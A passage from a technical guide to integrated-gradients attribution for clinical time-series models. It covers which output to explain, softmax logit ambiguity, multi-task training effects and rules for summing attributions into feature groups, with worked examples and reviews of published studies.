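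5. Change the placeholder without retraining. To add $c$ to the placeholder, subtract $c$ times each first-layer weight of the value channel from the matching weight of the indicator. The predictions must stay the same, and so must the sum for the pair. If they don't, there is a bug. If only the split between value and indicator changes, don't interpret the two separately.

6. Retrain with at least one other reasonable encoding and several random seeds for each. For carried-forward values, try adding the time since the last measurement as an input. For model-based estimates, keep the indicator and list which features went into the estimates, so that readers know where the information in a filled value came from.

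## Choosing the output to explain and the tasks to train on

The analyst chooses the target output $F$ as well as the input settings (the baseline, scaling and placeholders). Most networks produce several numbers, and the analyst can express one prediction as a logit, a probability or a loss. Training the network on more tasks raises a separate problem, because it changes the function that computes all of these numbers.

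### Logits, probabilities and losses

A classifier with several classes computes a logit $z_c$ for each class $c$ and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question usually has a single logit $z$ and uses the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

Researchers who use integrated gradients disagree about which model output to explain. Jang and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses the logit, because the sigmoid's gradient almost vanishes when its output is near 0 or 1.

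If the logit is linear in the features, explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the size of the attributions but not their proportions. Suppose the earlier risk score is a logit. The patient's score of 4.2 corresponds to a probability of 98.5%, and the population mean's score of 2.35 corresponds to 91.3%. The sigmoid multiplies both features' gradients by the same factor at each point on the path, so heart rate keeps its 32% share. Its attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.023, and lactate's falls from 1.25 to 0.049.

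Subtracting 4 from every patient's logit, as might suit a hospital where the disease is rarer, leaves the logit attributions unchanged but raises lactate's attribution for the probability from 0.049 to 0.26. Choosing the logit or the probability also affects averages over many patients, because patients whose risk changes by many percentage points dominate the average of probability attributions.

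In a nonlinear network, the choice can also change the proportions. In a constructed example, the logit is $z = 4\min(2x_1, 1) + 4\max(2x_2 - 1, 0)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. The first feature raises the logit by 4 during the first half of the path, and the second feature raises it by another 4 during the second half.

| Target output | Value at baseline | Value at input | Attribution, $x_1$ | Attribution, $x_2$ |
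|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.482 | 0.018 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.0003 | 0.675 | 0.018 |

The probability has already reached 98.2% when $x_2$ starts to act, so $x_2$ receives almost no attribution, even though either feature alone would have raised the probability to 98.2%. Integrated gradients solves the saturation problem for the *total* attribution, which is correct in every row, but the split of a saturating output still favours features that act early on the path.

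The loss is a less common target. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$ for the correct class, so its attributions are those of the log-probability with the signs reversed. Computing it requires the correct answer, so it is useful for studying errors but not for explaining a live prediction. The loss also saturates as $p$ approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces outputs to training examples instead of input features, shows that the gradient of the loss is $1 - p$ times that of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it is a hundredth as large when $p$ is 99%.

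### A term that every logit shares

The logit has a different weakness in a classifier with a softmax. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{h(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c .$$

By linearity, however, the attributions of each logit change by the attributions of $h$. In a constructed case with two classes, the logits are $z_1 = 2x_1$ and $z_2 = 0$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. Adding $h(x) = 3x_2$ to both logits has these effects on the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$:

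| Target output | Original model | After adding $3x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Second logit | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| First logit minus second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of first class | (0.38, 0) | (0.38, 0) |

The second feature has no influence on the prediction, but it now has the largest attribution for the first logit. The two models give the same probabilities on every possible input, including all the points on the path, so no test of their predictions could distinguish them. In the earlier examples, the models agreed on the data but disagreed elsewhere.

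Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out this ambiguity in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and concluded that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked the invariance numerically by rewriting a small softmax layer in 100 ways, each including a shared shift that depended on the input. The probabilities never changed by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

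*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the ambiguity to corrupt the explanations of an image classifier. Lerma and Lucas added 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. Heatmaps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps of the probabilities stayed the same. They used Grad-CAM, which works with gradients inside the network, but the same algebra applies to integrated gradients.

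More training would not repair the altered model, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its gradient with respect to the shared term is therefore zero. Unaltered models are also affected. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are $p_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and they sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the last layer's weights over the classes at its random starting value. As a result, part of each logit's attribution is left over from initialisation, unless a penalty on the weights has shrunk it.

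The shared term may also be meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a logit as the log of an unnormalised joint density of the input and the class. Under this reading, the shared term reflects how typical the input is, and a logit's attributions partly explain why a record looks typical. In their experiments on small photographs, strengthening the logits' link to the data's density during training improved the gradient maps, and weakening it made them worse. But a doctor who asks why the model predicts sepsis doesn't want to know why the record looks typical.

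A *constant* added to every logit is less of a problem for integrated gradients, because it cancels in $F(x) - F(x')$, but it can ruin methods that divide up the output itself. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100, so such a method mostly explains an arbitrary offset. The paper first subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, which also removes any shared term that depends on the input.

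The ambiguity doesn't affect a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit, because that logit is already the log-odds. It takes a different form in models that squash their logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every logit before a tanh cap changes the probabilities. For those models, the analyst should take differences after the cap.

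### Explaining one class against another

The difference between two logits removes the shared term and doesn't flatten as a probability does. It equals $\log(p_1/p_2)$, so it can be calculated from the probabilities alone. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses this fact to study language models available only through an interface that returns log-probabilities. Because integrated gradients is linear, subtracting existing attributions for one logit from those for the other gives the attributions for their difference.

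Explaining the difference between two logits also reveals features that act through the rival class. In a constructed example, the logits are $2x_1$ for sepsis and $3x_2$ for heart failure. At $(1, 1)$, the sepsis logit gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero, although raising $x_2$ makes sepsis less probable. The sepsis logit minus the heart failure logit gives $x_2$ an attribution of −3. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes outputs to components inside language models, reports a similar limitation. Because its method stops at the logit, it misses components that suppress an answer.

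With more than two classes, the gradient of a probability combines all of these differences:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_{t,d}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{t,d}} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right) .$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM heatmaps. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability, and integrated gradients recalculates these weights at every point on the path. To compare one class with all the others without saturation, the analyst can explain its log-odds:

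$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k} .$$

In *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and healthy controls from recordings of blood oxygen in the front of the brain, with 22 channels and 600 time points. They explained the logit of the class of interest, such as the predicted one, to reduce the coupling between gradients that the softmax introduces. But that coupling also removes the shared term, so without it, a channel that raises all three logits equally would get a large attribution even though it doesn't help separate the groups.

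Wang and colleagues tested whether the attributions differed between diagnostic groups. If they explained each participant's predicted class, they explained a different logit for most schizophrenia patients than for most bipolar patients. Some of the group differences could then come from the change of logit rather than from the brain recordings. To study how the model separates the two disorders, it would be better to explain the schizophrenia logit minus the bipolar logit for every participant.

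### Experiments comparing target outputs

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much the choice matters in a language model. It held everything else fixed, explained the same output token in different ways and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
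| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Attributions agree least between the probability and the log-probability, even though these two targets always rank *outputs* identically. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is $p$ times that of the log-probability, so both gradients rank the inputs in the same order. The disagreement presumably arises because $p$ changes between the points at which integrated gradients evaluates the model.

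Experiments have given opposite answers on whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that integrated gradients should use probabilities, because two equally well-trained models can have the same probabilities and very different logits. They add that the gradient of one class's probability determines the gradient of the loss, while the gradient of one logit doesn't. Results in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) support using probabilities. The paper's variant of integrated gradients, which follows a different path, had a lower faithfulness score with logits than with probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.13 on average. The ranking of the methods it compared did not change.

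That paper's explanation is that saturated logits produce tiny or unstable gradients. This is odd, because the softmax saturates the probabilities, not the logits. Explaining the probability would also have a built-in advantage if the faithfulness score measures how the probability changes as pixels are added or removed.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse. It trained image classifiers on data in which a planted pattern always went with a chosen class, so the correct attribution was known to be the pattern's pixels. Integrated gradients and related methods located these pixels better when explaining logits than probabilities. The gap narrowed on datasets with more classes, and a target that contrasted the chosen class with the others did about as well as the logit. The planted pattern makes the classifier almost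 certain, so the probability is likely flat along much of the path, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$ above.

None of these experiments used clinical sequences, so the algebra is a better guide than the scores. Based on the algebra, the log-odds or a logit difference is the better output to explain for most questions about a classification. Probabilities are suitable when readers need the attributions to add up to a change in percentage points, provided the analyst also plots the probability along the integration path to see where it flattens.

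### Forecast horizons and repeated predictions

A forecasting model has a different output for each horizon, and each can depend on different inputs. In a constructed example, a model forecasts how far a patient's heart rate will be above or below its usual level. It uses the latest reading, which is 30 above that level, and the average over the previous day, which is 10 above.

| Horizon | Weight, latest | Weight, daily average | Attribution, latest | Attribution, daily average |
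|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean of the two | 0.55 | 0.45 | 16.5 | 4.5 |

The latest reading dominates the one-hour forecast but not the 24-hour forecast. Averaging across horizons hides this reversal because the one-hour forecast differs more from the baseline. A claim that the model "relies on the latest reading" should therefore specify the forecast horizon.

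Monitoring models produce a new output at every time step, so a record with 1,100 time steps has 1,100 outputs. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) points out that integrated gradients and similar methods give a separate table of attributions for each output, with no interpretable way to combine the tables.

Because integrated gradients is linear, the analyst can add the attribution tables, and the result explains the sum of the outputs. Early readings get more attribution in that sum if later outputs still depend on them. Suppose each hourly score adds 0.01 for every beat above the baseline in each heart rate reading so far. A reading 10 beats above the baseline then adds 0.1 to that hour's score and to every later one. Over 24 hours, its total attribution is 2.4 if it comes in the first hour and 0.1 if it comes in the last.

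Subtracting one table from another is often more useful. The attributions for the score at hour 200 minus those for hour 199 show what raised the alarm between the two hours. In a model that reads only the past, the reading at hour 200 has no attribution for the score at hour 199, so subtraction leaves its attribution unchanged. A bidirectional model also uses later readings, so an explanation of an early score may depend on measurements taken after that hour.

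### Adding attributions over tasks

Analysts using a multi-task model may want a single importance for each feature across all tasks. Because integrated gradients is linear, summing a feature's attributions over the tasks gives its attribution for the summed output $F = \sum_k F_k$, so each task counts in proportion to the size of its output.

In a constructed example, a model predicts length of stay and the logit of death. Relative to the baseline, heart rate adds 2 days to the stay and 0.2 to the logit, while lactate adds 0.5 days to the stay and 1.0 to the logit.

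| Unit for length of stay | Summed attribution, heart rate | Summed attribution, lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 48.2 | 13.0 |
| Days | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Weeks | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Expressing the length of stay in weeks instead of days makes lactate the more important feature. Dividing each task's attributions by the standard deviation of its output over a stated group of patients removes the units, but it still gives every task equal weight, which may not match the hospital's priorities.

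Attributions can also cancel when they are summed across tasks. If lactate adds 1.0 to the logit for death and subtracts 1.0 from the logit for going home this week, its attributions sum to zero, although it affects both. Softmax class probabilities add up to 1 for every input, so each entry's attributions to them always sum to exactly zero over the classes. Taking the absolute value for each task before summing prevents cancellation, but the results no longer add up to a difference in output.

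There is also a theoretical reason to keep tasks separate. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) extend the standard axioms for Shapley values to models with several outputs. They require that the attributions add up to the whole vector of outputs, that interchangeable features get equal credit, that unused features get none, and that the rule is linear. They prove that the only rule satisfying these conditions treats each output separately. The formula for integrated gradients also uses one output at a time. The attributions for death therefore depend only on the function that predicts death, however much two tasks share inside the network, so training on a second task can change those attributions only by changing that function.

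### A second task that changes the first task's attributions

A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are noisy copies of one signal, like readings from two sensors on the same patient. The signal has a variance of 1, and each copy adds independent noise with a variance of 0.02. Task A is to predict the signal. The best linear model trained on this task alone gives each copy a weight of 0.495 and has a mean squared error of 0.010.

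Now task B is to predict $x_2$ itself, noise included, and the two tasks share a single number as their representation. Task A can only rescale that number. If task B has a much larger weight in the loss, the shared number becomes $x_2$, because that is best for task B. Task A then multiplies $x_2$ by 0.980, and task A's error rises to 0.020.

For the input $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, task A's attributions equal its weights:

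| Weight of task B's loss relative to A's | Attribution, $x_1$ | Attribution, $x_2$ | Error, task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task A alone) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.744 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.939 | 0.018 |
| Very large | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

The first copy's share of the attribution falls from half to almost none, while the share of the signal's variance that the model explains falls only from 99% to 98%. Even with equal weights, $x_1$ loses half of its attribution, and the error hardly changes. The attributions in all four rows are correct for their models, but the last row doesn't show that $x_1$ contains little information about the signal.

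The narrow representation causes the shift. With two shared numbers, the network could store both inputs, and the weights for task A could return to 0.495. Real networks have wider shared layers but also more tasks and features, and a penalty on the weights can favour solutions in which task A reuses features learned for task B.

### Multi-output and single-output models compared

Biccari and colleagues also ran the closest available experiment. They predicted chronological age, a metabolic risk score called MetSCORE, and sex from blood and clinical measurements of 15,931 people. One network predicted all three with equal loss weights, and three separate networks of the same design predicted one each. They computed Shapley values with DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks, and compared the importance of all features between the joint and the separate models:

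| Target | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | $R^2$ = 0.653 | $R^2$ = 0.621 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | $R^2$ = 0.817 | $R^2$ = 0.812 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 95.0% correct | 94.9% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

The main features ranked in largely the same order in both kinds of model, and a high or low value of each feature pushed predictions in the same direction in both. The joint model tended to give less extreme attributions. Biccari and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters acts as regularisation.

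This is reassuring for tabular data like theirs. However, they removed highly correlated inputs before training, which sensibly reduced redundancy but also removed many of the features that could have replaced each other, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do above. Hospital sequences contain many such features, for example the same measurement taken an hour apart.

Cosine similarity also changes little when attribution shifts between two features if other features have larger attributions. Suppose a third feature has an attribution of 2 in both the first and second rows of the sensor example. The cosine similarity between those rows is then 0.986, about the same as for age, although $x_1$ has lost half of its attribution. The rank correlations are more informative, and they are consistent with some reordering. Biccari and colleagues found this reordering mostly among the less important features. They report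 one fixed data split and no comparison across random seeds, so seed variation could account for some of the reordering.

They explain the agreement with a theorem: if two models' predictions differ by at most some amount on the data, their exact Shapley values differ by at most twice that amount. No such guarantee holds for integrated gradients. The exact values in the theorem average over plausible values of the missing features given the known ones, which spreads credit among correlated inputs. For the model in the sensor example that uses only $x_2$, they would be 0.48 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_2$, where integrated gradients gives 0 and 0.98. (DeepExplainer fills in background values without preserving these correlations, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the computed numbers either.)

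No one seems to have published a direct test of this kind with integrated gradients on a sequence model. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) evaluates integrated gradients on hospital records for predicting death, diabetic ketoacidosis and length of stay. It compares explanation methods and network designs, but does not compare joint with separate training. There are good reasons to expect multi-task training to change attributions in sequence models, but no one seems to have measured by how much.

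### When joint training should stabilise attributions

Joint training should make attributions more stable when the tasks depend on the same signal and each has too little data to determine how to use correlated inputs. Suppose task A uses the two sensors above and has only 100 records, and its labels are the signal plus noise with a variance of 1. The standard error of the weight on $x_1$ is then about 0.5, as large as the weight itself, so another sample could easily make the attribution negative. If four tasks have independent label noise and share a one-number representation of the same signal, pooling them roughly halves the standard error.

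Joint training should shift attributions when the second task favours one of several interchangeable inputs, as task B favours $x_2$. The shift should grow with the second task's influence and shrink as the shared layer gets wider. Equal loss weights don't guarantee equal influence. For example, predicting age in decades instead of years divides the squared error by 100, which has the same effect as dividing that task's loss weight by 100.

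Singh and colleagues found that missingness indicators can help much more with predicting length of stay than with predicting death. Training one model on both tasks would strongly favour representing which tests clinicians did not order, and the model might then use that information to predict death. If it did, attribution for death would move from the measured values to the indicators.

Both effects can occur together. When task B dominates, every random seed produces a model that relies on $x_2$, so the attributions agree closely across seeds but differ greatly from those of the single-task model. Agreement between seeds therefore can't show that adding a task didn't change the attributions.

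An analyst who must use a multi-task model can train single-task versions with the same inputs and compare the attributions for the same target output. If the attributions differ by more than seed variation, retraining the multi-task model with a lower weight on the other tasks, or with a wider shared layer, will help find the cause. In the sensor example, either change would restore the attribution of $x_1$.

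## Adding attributions up into feature groups

An explanation with thousands of attributions is too long to read, so analysts usually add them up and report one total for each feature group, such as vital signs or laboratory tests. A group's total can be more stable than its individual attributions, because moving credit between two features in the same group doesn't change the total. But the rule for adding up attributions is another modelling choice, and changing it can reverse the ranking of the groups even when the model, baseline and data stay the same.

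### When to drop the signs

Analysts commonly sum attributions over embedding dimensions, if the model uses them, then over time and the features in a group, and finally average over patients. They can take absolute values before any of these steps, after the last one, or not at all. Taking them earlier gives an equal or larger total, because attributions with opposite signs no longer cancel. The totals add up to the output difference only if the signs are kept throughout.

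In a constructed example, group A has attributions of +2, −2 and +1 at three successive hours, and group B has 0.5 at each hour. Signed totals put B first, by 1.5 to 1. Absolute totals put A first, by 5 to 1.5. A's group share, meaning its total divided by the total for all groups, is 40% under the first rule and 77% under the second. Now suppose there is a second patient with the same attributions for B but with all of A's signs reversed. The averages over the two patients are:

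| Absolute value taken | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| For every entry | 5 | 1.5 |
| After adding up over time | 1 | 1.5 |
| After averaging over patients | 0 | 1.5 |

There is a good case for keeping the signs when summing attributions over time. A model that responds to the *rise* in heart rate between two hours has a positive weight on the later reading and a negative weight on the earlier one. If a patient's heart rate is steadily high, the two attributions might be +2 and −2. The high heart rate hasn't changed the score, so a total of 0 is right and an absolute total of 4 is misleading. Signed sums also remove some of the arbitrary variation between trained models. The three linear models with equal hourly readings, described earlier, split the credit between the two hours differently, but heart rate's signed total is 0.6 in all of them, while the absolute totals are 0.6, 0.6 and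 1.8.

In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) chose absolute values for the opposite reason. They point out that a vital sign can push the prediction up at one moment and down at another, so a signed sum could hide a feature that the model uses heavily. This is a fair concern if the aim is to list the signals the model responds to. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately addresses this concern and preserves the direction. Group A then has +3 and −2 for the first patient, and a reader can calculate both the signed and absolute totals from these.

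Averaging signed attributions over patients can hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative values cancel. If the score is linear and the baseline is the population mean, each feature's average attribution over that population is exactly zero, whatever its weight. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) decides which channels of a time series to keep by averaging attributions either before or after taking absolute values. Averaging first plays down features whose role changes sign across the dataset, while taking absolute values first picks out the most active features. Both worked in the paper's experiments, but with a mean baseline, averaging first could discard an important linear feature. Signed averages make more sense for a subgroup, such as the patients who later died, because they show how that subgroup differs from the baseline.

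Signed shares are also harder to understand than totals when groups have opposite signs. If one group totals +3 and the other −2.5, their shares of the net 0.5 are 600% and −500%.

### Group size and noise

Suppose one group has twenty features with an attribution of 0.1 each, and another has two features with 0.6 each. The larger group has the higher sum (2.0 versus 1.2) but the lower mean (0.1 versus 0.6). The sum measures the contribution of the whole group, and the mean measures that of a typical member.

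Adding unused features to a group pulls its mean attribution toward zero. Ten of them would lower the smaller group's mean to 0.1, the same as the larger group's, but leave its sum at 1.2. Storing a feature as several copies that share its attribution has a similar effect. The sum is therefore the better default for signed attributions, as long as the report also gives each group's size.

The number of time steps matters in the same way. *GCTRNet*, which presents a network for detecting premature heartbeats in electrocardiograms, measures the share of absolute attribution inside windows around the beat. For a comparison network, the share was 0.61 in a 0.3-second window, 0.69 in a 0.5-second window and 0.73 in a 0.6-second window. A wider window can only raise the share. Dividing by time shows that the attribution is concentrated around the beat, with about 0.20 per tenth of a second in the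 narrowest window and about 0.04 in the time added by the wider ones.

Absolute totals have a more serious problem, because noise accumulates in them. Suppose a model makes no real use of a group, and the group's $n$ attributions $a_i$ are independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average size of one attribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma \approx 0.8\sigma$, so the expected absolute total is

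$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i| \approx 0.8\, n \sigma .$$

For the signed total, the variances add up to $n\sigma^2$. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, and the expected size is

$$\mathbb{E} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \right| \approx 0.8 \sqrt{n}\, \sigma .$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, this gives:

| Entries in the group | Absolute total | Typical size of signed total |
|---|---|---|
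| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

A feature with a single genuine attribution of 1 would rank below the 400 noise entries by absolute total but well above them by signed total. Including more patients doesn't correct the ranking by absolute total, because the noise's average absolute total stays near 3.2.

Noise in real attributions is correlated across entries. If the noise in every pair of the 400 entries had a correlation of 0.1, the typical signed total would rise from 0.16 to about 1.0. If the noise consists of credit moving between neighbouring hours, the correlations are negative and the signed total varies less than it would with independent noise. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* found that attribution tables for outputs five minutes apart differed sharply, even when the patient was in circulatory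 failure at both times. Comparing the signed group totals for the two outputs would show whether credit had only moved within the groups.

The number of entries could have affected the results of Kapur and colleagues. Their transformer reads vital signs once a second for 15 minutes, so heart rate has 900 entries, while age has one. They found that vital signs contributed more than demographics, but summing absolute attributions would tend to give that result even if they were all noise. Separate evidence does support the conclusion, since a model with only the vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.846 for respiratory deterioration, against 0.669 for a model with only the baseline information. The high rank of the diagnosis is harder to judge, because the diagnosis enters the model as a 768-dimensional embedding, and taking absolute values before summing over those dimensions would inflate its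 total.

To allow for noise, one can draw many random sets of features, each the same size as the group, and total their attributions by the same rule. If the group's total is no larger than most of these, its rank may come only from the number of features in it.

### Rules in published clinical studies

Clinical studies that use integrated gradients on sequences differ widely in how they sum attributions. Mamandipoor and colleagues, whose kidney models appeared earlier, let positive and negative attributions cancel over time but not between patients. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, counted how often each diagnosis or medication code ranked in the top 10% of its record by attribution. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, summed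 all attributions with their signs. The last column applies each rule to the two constructed patients above, without frequency corrections and with the highest of the six entries treated as the top 10%.

| Study | Outcome | Rule | First in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapur and colleagues | Deterioration during transport | Absolute values throughout | A |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Renal replacement therapy | Signed sum over 12 hours, absolute value for each patient, average over patients | B |
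| Zheng and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer | Frequency among the top 10%, relative to how often the code occurs | A |
| Kotula and colleagues | Intensive care or death within 24 hours | Signed sum over embedding dimensions, time steps and hospital stays, multiplied by a weight for rarity | B |

Rankings from different studies are therefore not comparable, even if the models and patients are similar.

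If attributions were pure noise, every code would be in the top 10% about a tenth of the time under the rule that Zheng and colleagues use, however common the code was. But the scores of rare codes vary a lot. A code that occurs only five times would have a 41% chance of reaching the top 10% at least once, which would give it a score of 20% or more, so a long list of codes will have some rare ones near the top by luck. The rule also counts a code that just makes the top 10% the same as one that dominates the prediction. Zheng and colleagues applied the rule to the 1,000 trajectories with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest, so the resulting list describes the model's most confident predictions. They chose these because they considered attributions for middling risks less informative.

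Kotula and colleagues studied medical concepts extracted from clinical notes. A sum over hospital stays favours common concepts, so they multiplied it by the inverse document frequency, $\log(N/n_j)$, where $N$ is the number of stays (5,000 in their data) and $n_j$ is the number that mention concept $j$. This changes the preference for common concepts but doesn't remove it. If a concept has the same total attribution in every stay that mentions it, its score is proportional to $n_j \log(N/n_j)$, which is largest when the concept appears in about 37% of stays. A concept in 1% of stays needs eight times as much attribution per stay to get the same score, and a concept in every stay scores zero.

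Each prediction also uses up to 360 of the most recent concepts, so a single mention can stay in the input for many time steps. Summing over time can therefore count that mention repeatedly, which gives long stays more influence. Dividing the sum by the number of stays that mention the concept, and reporting that number separately, would make the result easier to interpret.

*Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* uses SHAP instead of integrated gradients and corrects for frequency at the level of individual measurements. It sets the values for padding to zero and averages absolute values only over positions with a measurement. This prevents features from ranking higher just because they are measured more often, but it also leaves out any effect of not measuring something.

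### Recoding the features within a group

A group of features can often be encoded in several equally good ways. For example, a hospital can store systolic and diastolic blood pressure, or diastolic pressure and the difference between the two. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) prove in *Why Groups Matter* that integrated gradients gives the group the same signed total under either encoding. Their result covers changes that combine features within the group, whereas affine scale invariance, discussed earlier, covers only changes to one feature at a time.

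Suppose the analyst replaces the features $x_B$ of group $B$ with $A x_B + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and converts the model and baseline to match. Write $\Delta$ for the group's distance from the baseline and $g$ for its gradient at some point on the path. The distance becomes $A\Delta$ and the gradient becomes $(A^{-1})^\top g$, so their product doesn't change:

$$(A\Delta)^\top (A^{-1})^\top g = \Delta^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} g = \Delta^\top g .$$

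An affine map also keeps the path straight, so the integrals are equal too.

The example in the paper comes from credit scoring. A lender can count payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late, or it can count all late payments and those more than three months late. In the first encoding, the probability of default is $\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two counts and $x_3$ is income. For a record of $(0, 40, 20)$ and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives:

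| Encoding of late payments | First count | More than three months late | Group total | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under and over three months | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All, and over three months | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The attribution for payments more than three months late halves, although its value and the prediction are the same. Only the group total is independent of the encoding. Baseline Shapley values, which switch features from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order, give the group about 1/2 in the first encoding and 2/3 in the second. (The paper prints the recoded record as (20, 20, 20), but its formula gives (40, 40, 20).)

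The same result explains why attributions should be added across an embedding's dimensions with their signs. Rotating an embedding and adjusting the next layer to compensate doesn't change the model's output. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding differs from its baseline by (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1) along the whole path. The attributions are 1 and −1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both are 0. The signed total is 0 in both cases, but the total of the absolute values falls from 2 to 0. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* adds up the dimensions with their signs, so its figure for each clinical event doesn't depend on the rotation.

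The guarantee doesn't apply to absolute totals. In the missing lactate example, a new placeholder changed the absolute total of the value and its indicator but not their signed total. The guarantee also requires the analyst to convert the baseline to the new encoding. A baseline with one late payment of each kind is (1, 1) in the first encoding and (2, 1) in the second. In the second encoding, (1, 1) would describe someone with no payments less than three months late.

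Retraining can also change the total, because a penalty on squared weights affects the two encodings differently, as it did with rescaled inputs. For the weights on late payments, the penalty is 5 in the first encoding ($1^2 + 2^2$) and 2 in the second ($1^2 + 1^2$). If the recoding mixes features from different groups, the guarantee applies only to the combined total of those groups.

Ratios also fall outside the guarantee, because they bend the path. In an example about company bankruptcy, Chen and colleagues replace retained earnings with earnings divided by total assets, and the group's total falls from 0.58 to 0.49. The size of this drop depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline ratio. The baseline has zero earnings and zero assets, so its ratio is undefined, and their figure corresponds to setting it to 0. Setting it to 1, the company's actual ratio, would bring the total back to 0.58.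 Intensive-care data contain similar ratios, such as blood oxygen divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, and the analyst should calculate their baseline values from a realistic record.

Chen and colleagues also object that a group's total can fall when its features get worse. Their example is $\sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3)$ with a baseline of zeros, where the first two features describe late payments. Increasing $x_1$ from 2 to 4, with the others at 2, lowers the late payments' total from 2.00 to 1.50. They call this absurd, but it happens because the probability is saturated, meaning it is already close to 1. The protective third feature offsets 1.00 of the late payments' total before the increase and only 0.50 afterwards. For the logit, the late payments' total rises from 40 to 60. The objection is a good reason to explain the logit here, but a weaker argument against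 adding up integrated gradients in general.

### Attributing to groups directly

An analyst can also treat a whole group as a single input. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) had to do this for categorical variables in emergency-medicine data, which take up one column for each possible value. It summed integrated gradients over each variable's columns, which preserves completeness, but for permutation tests it removed all of a variable's columns together.

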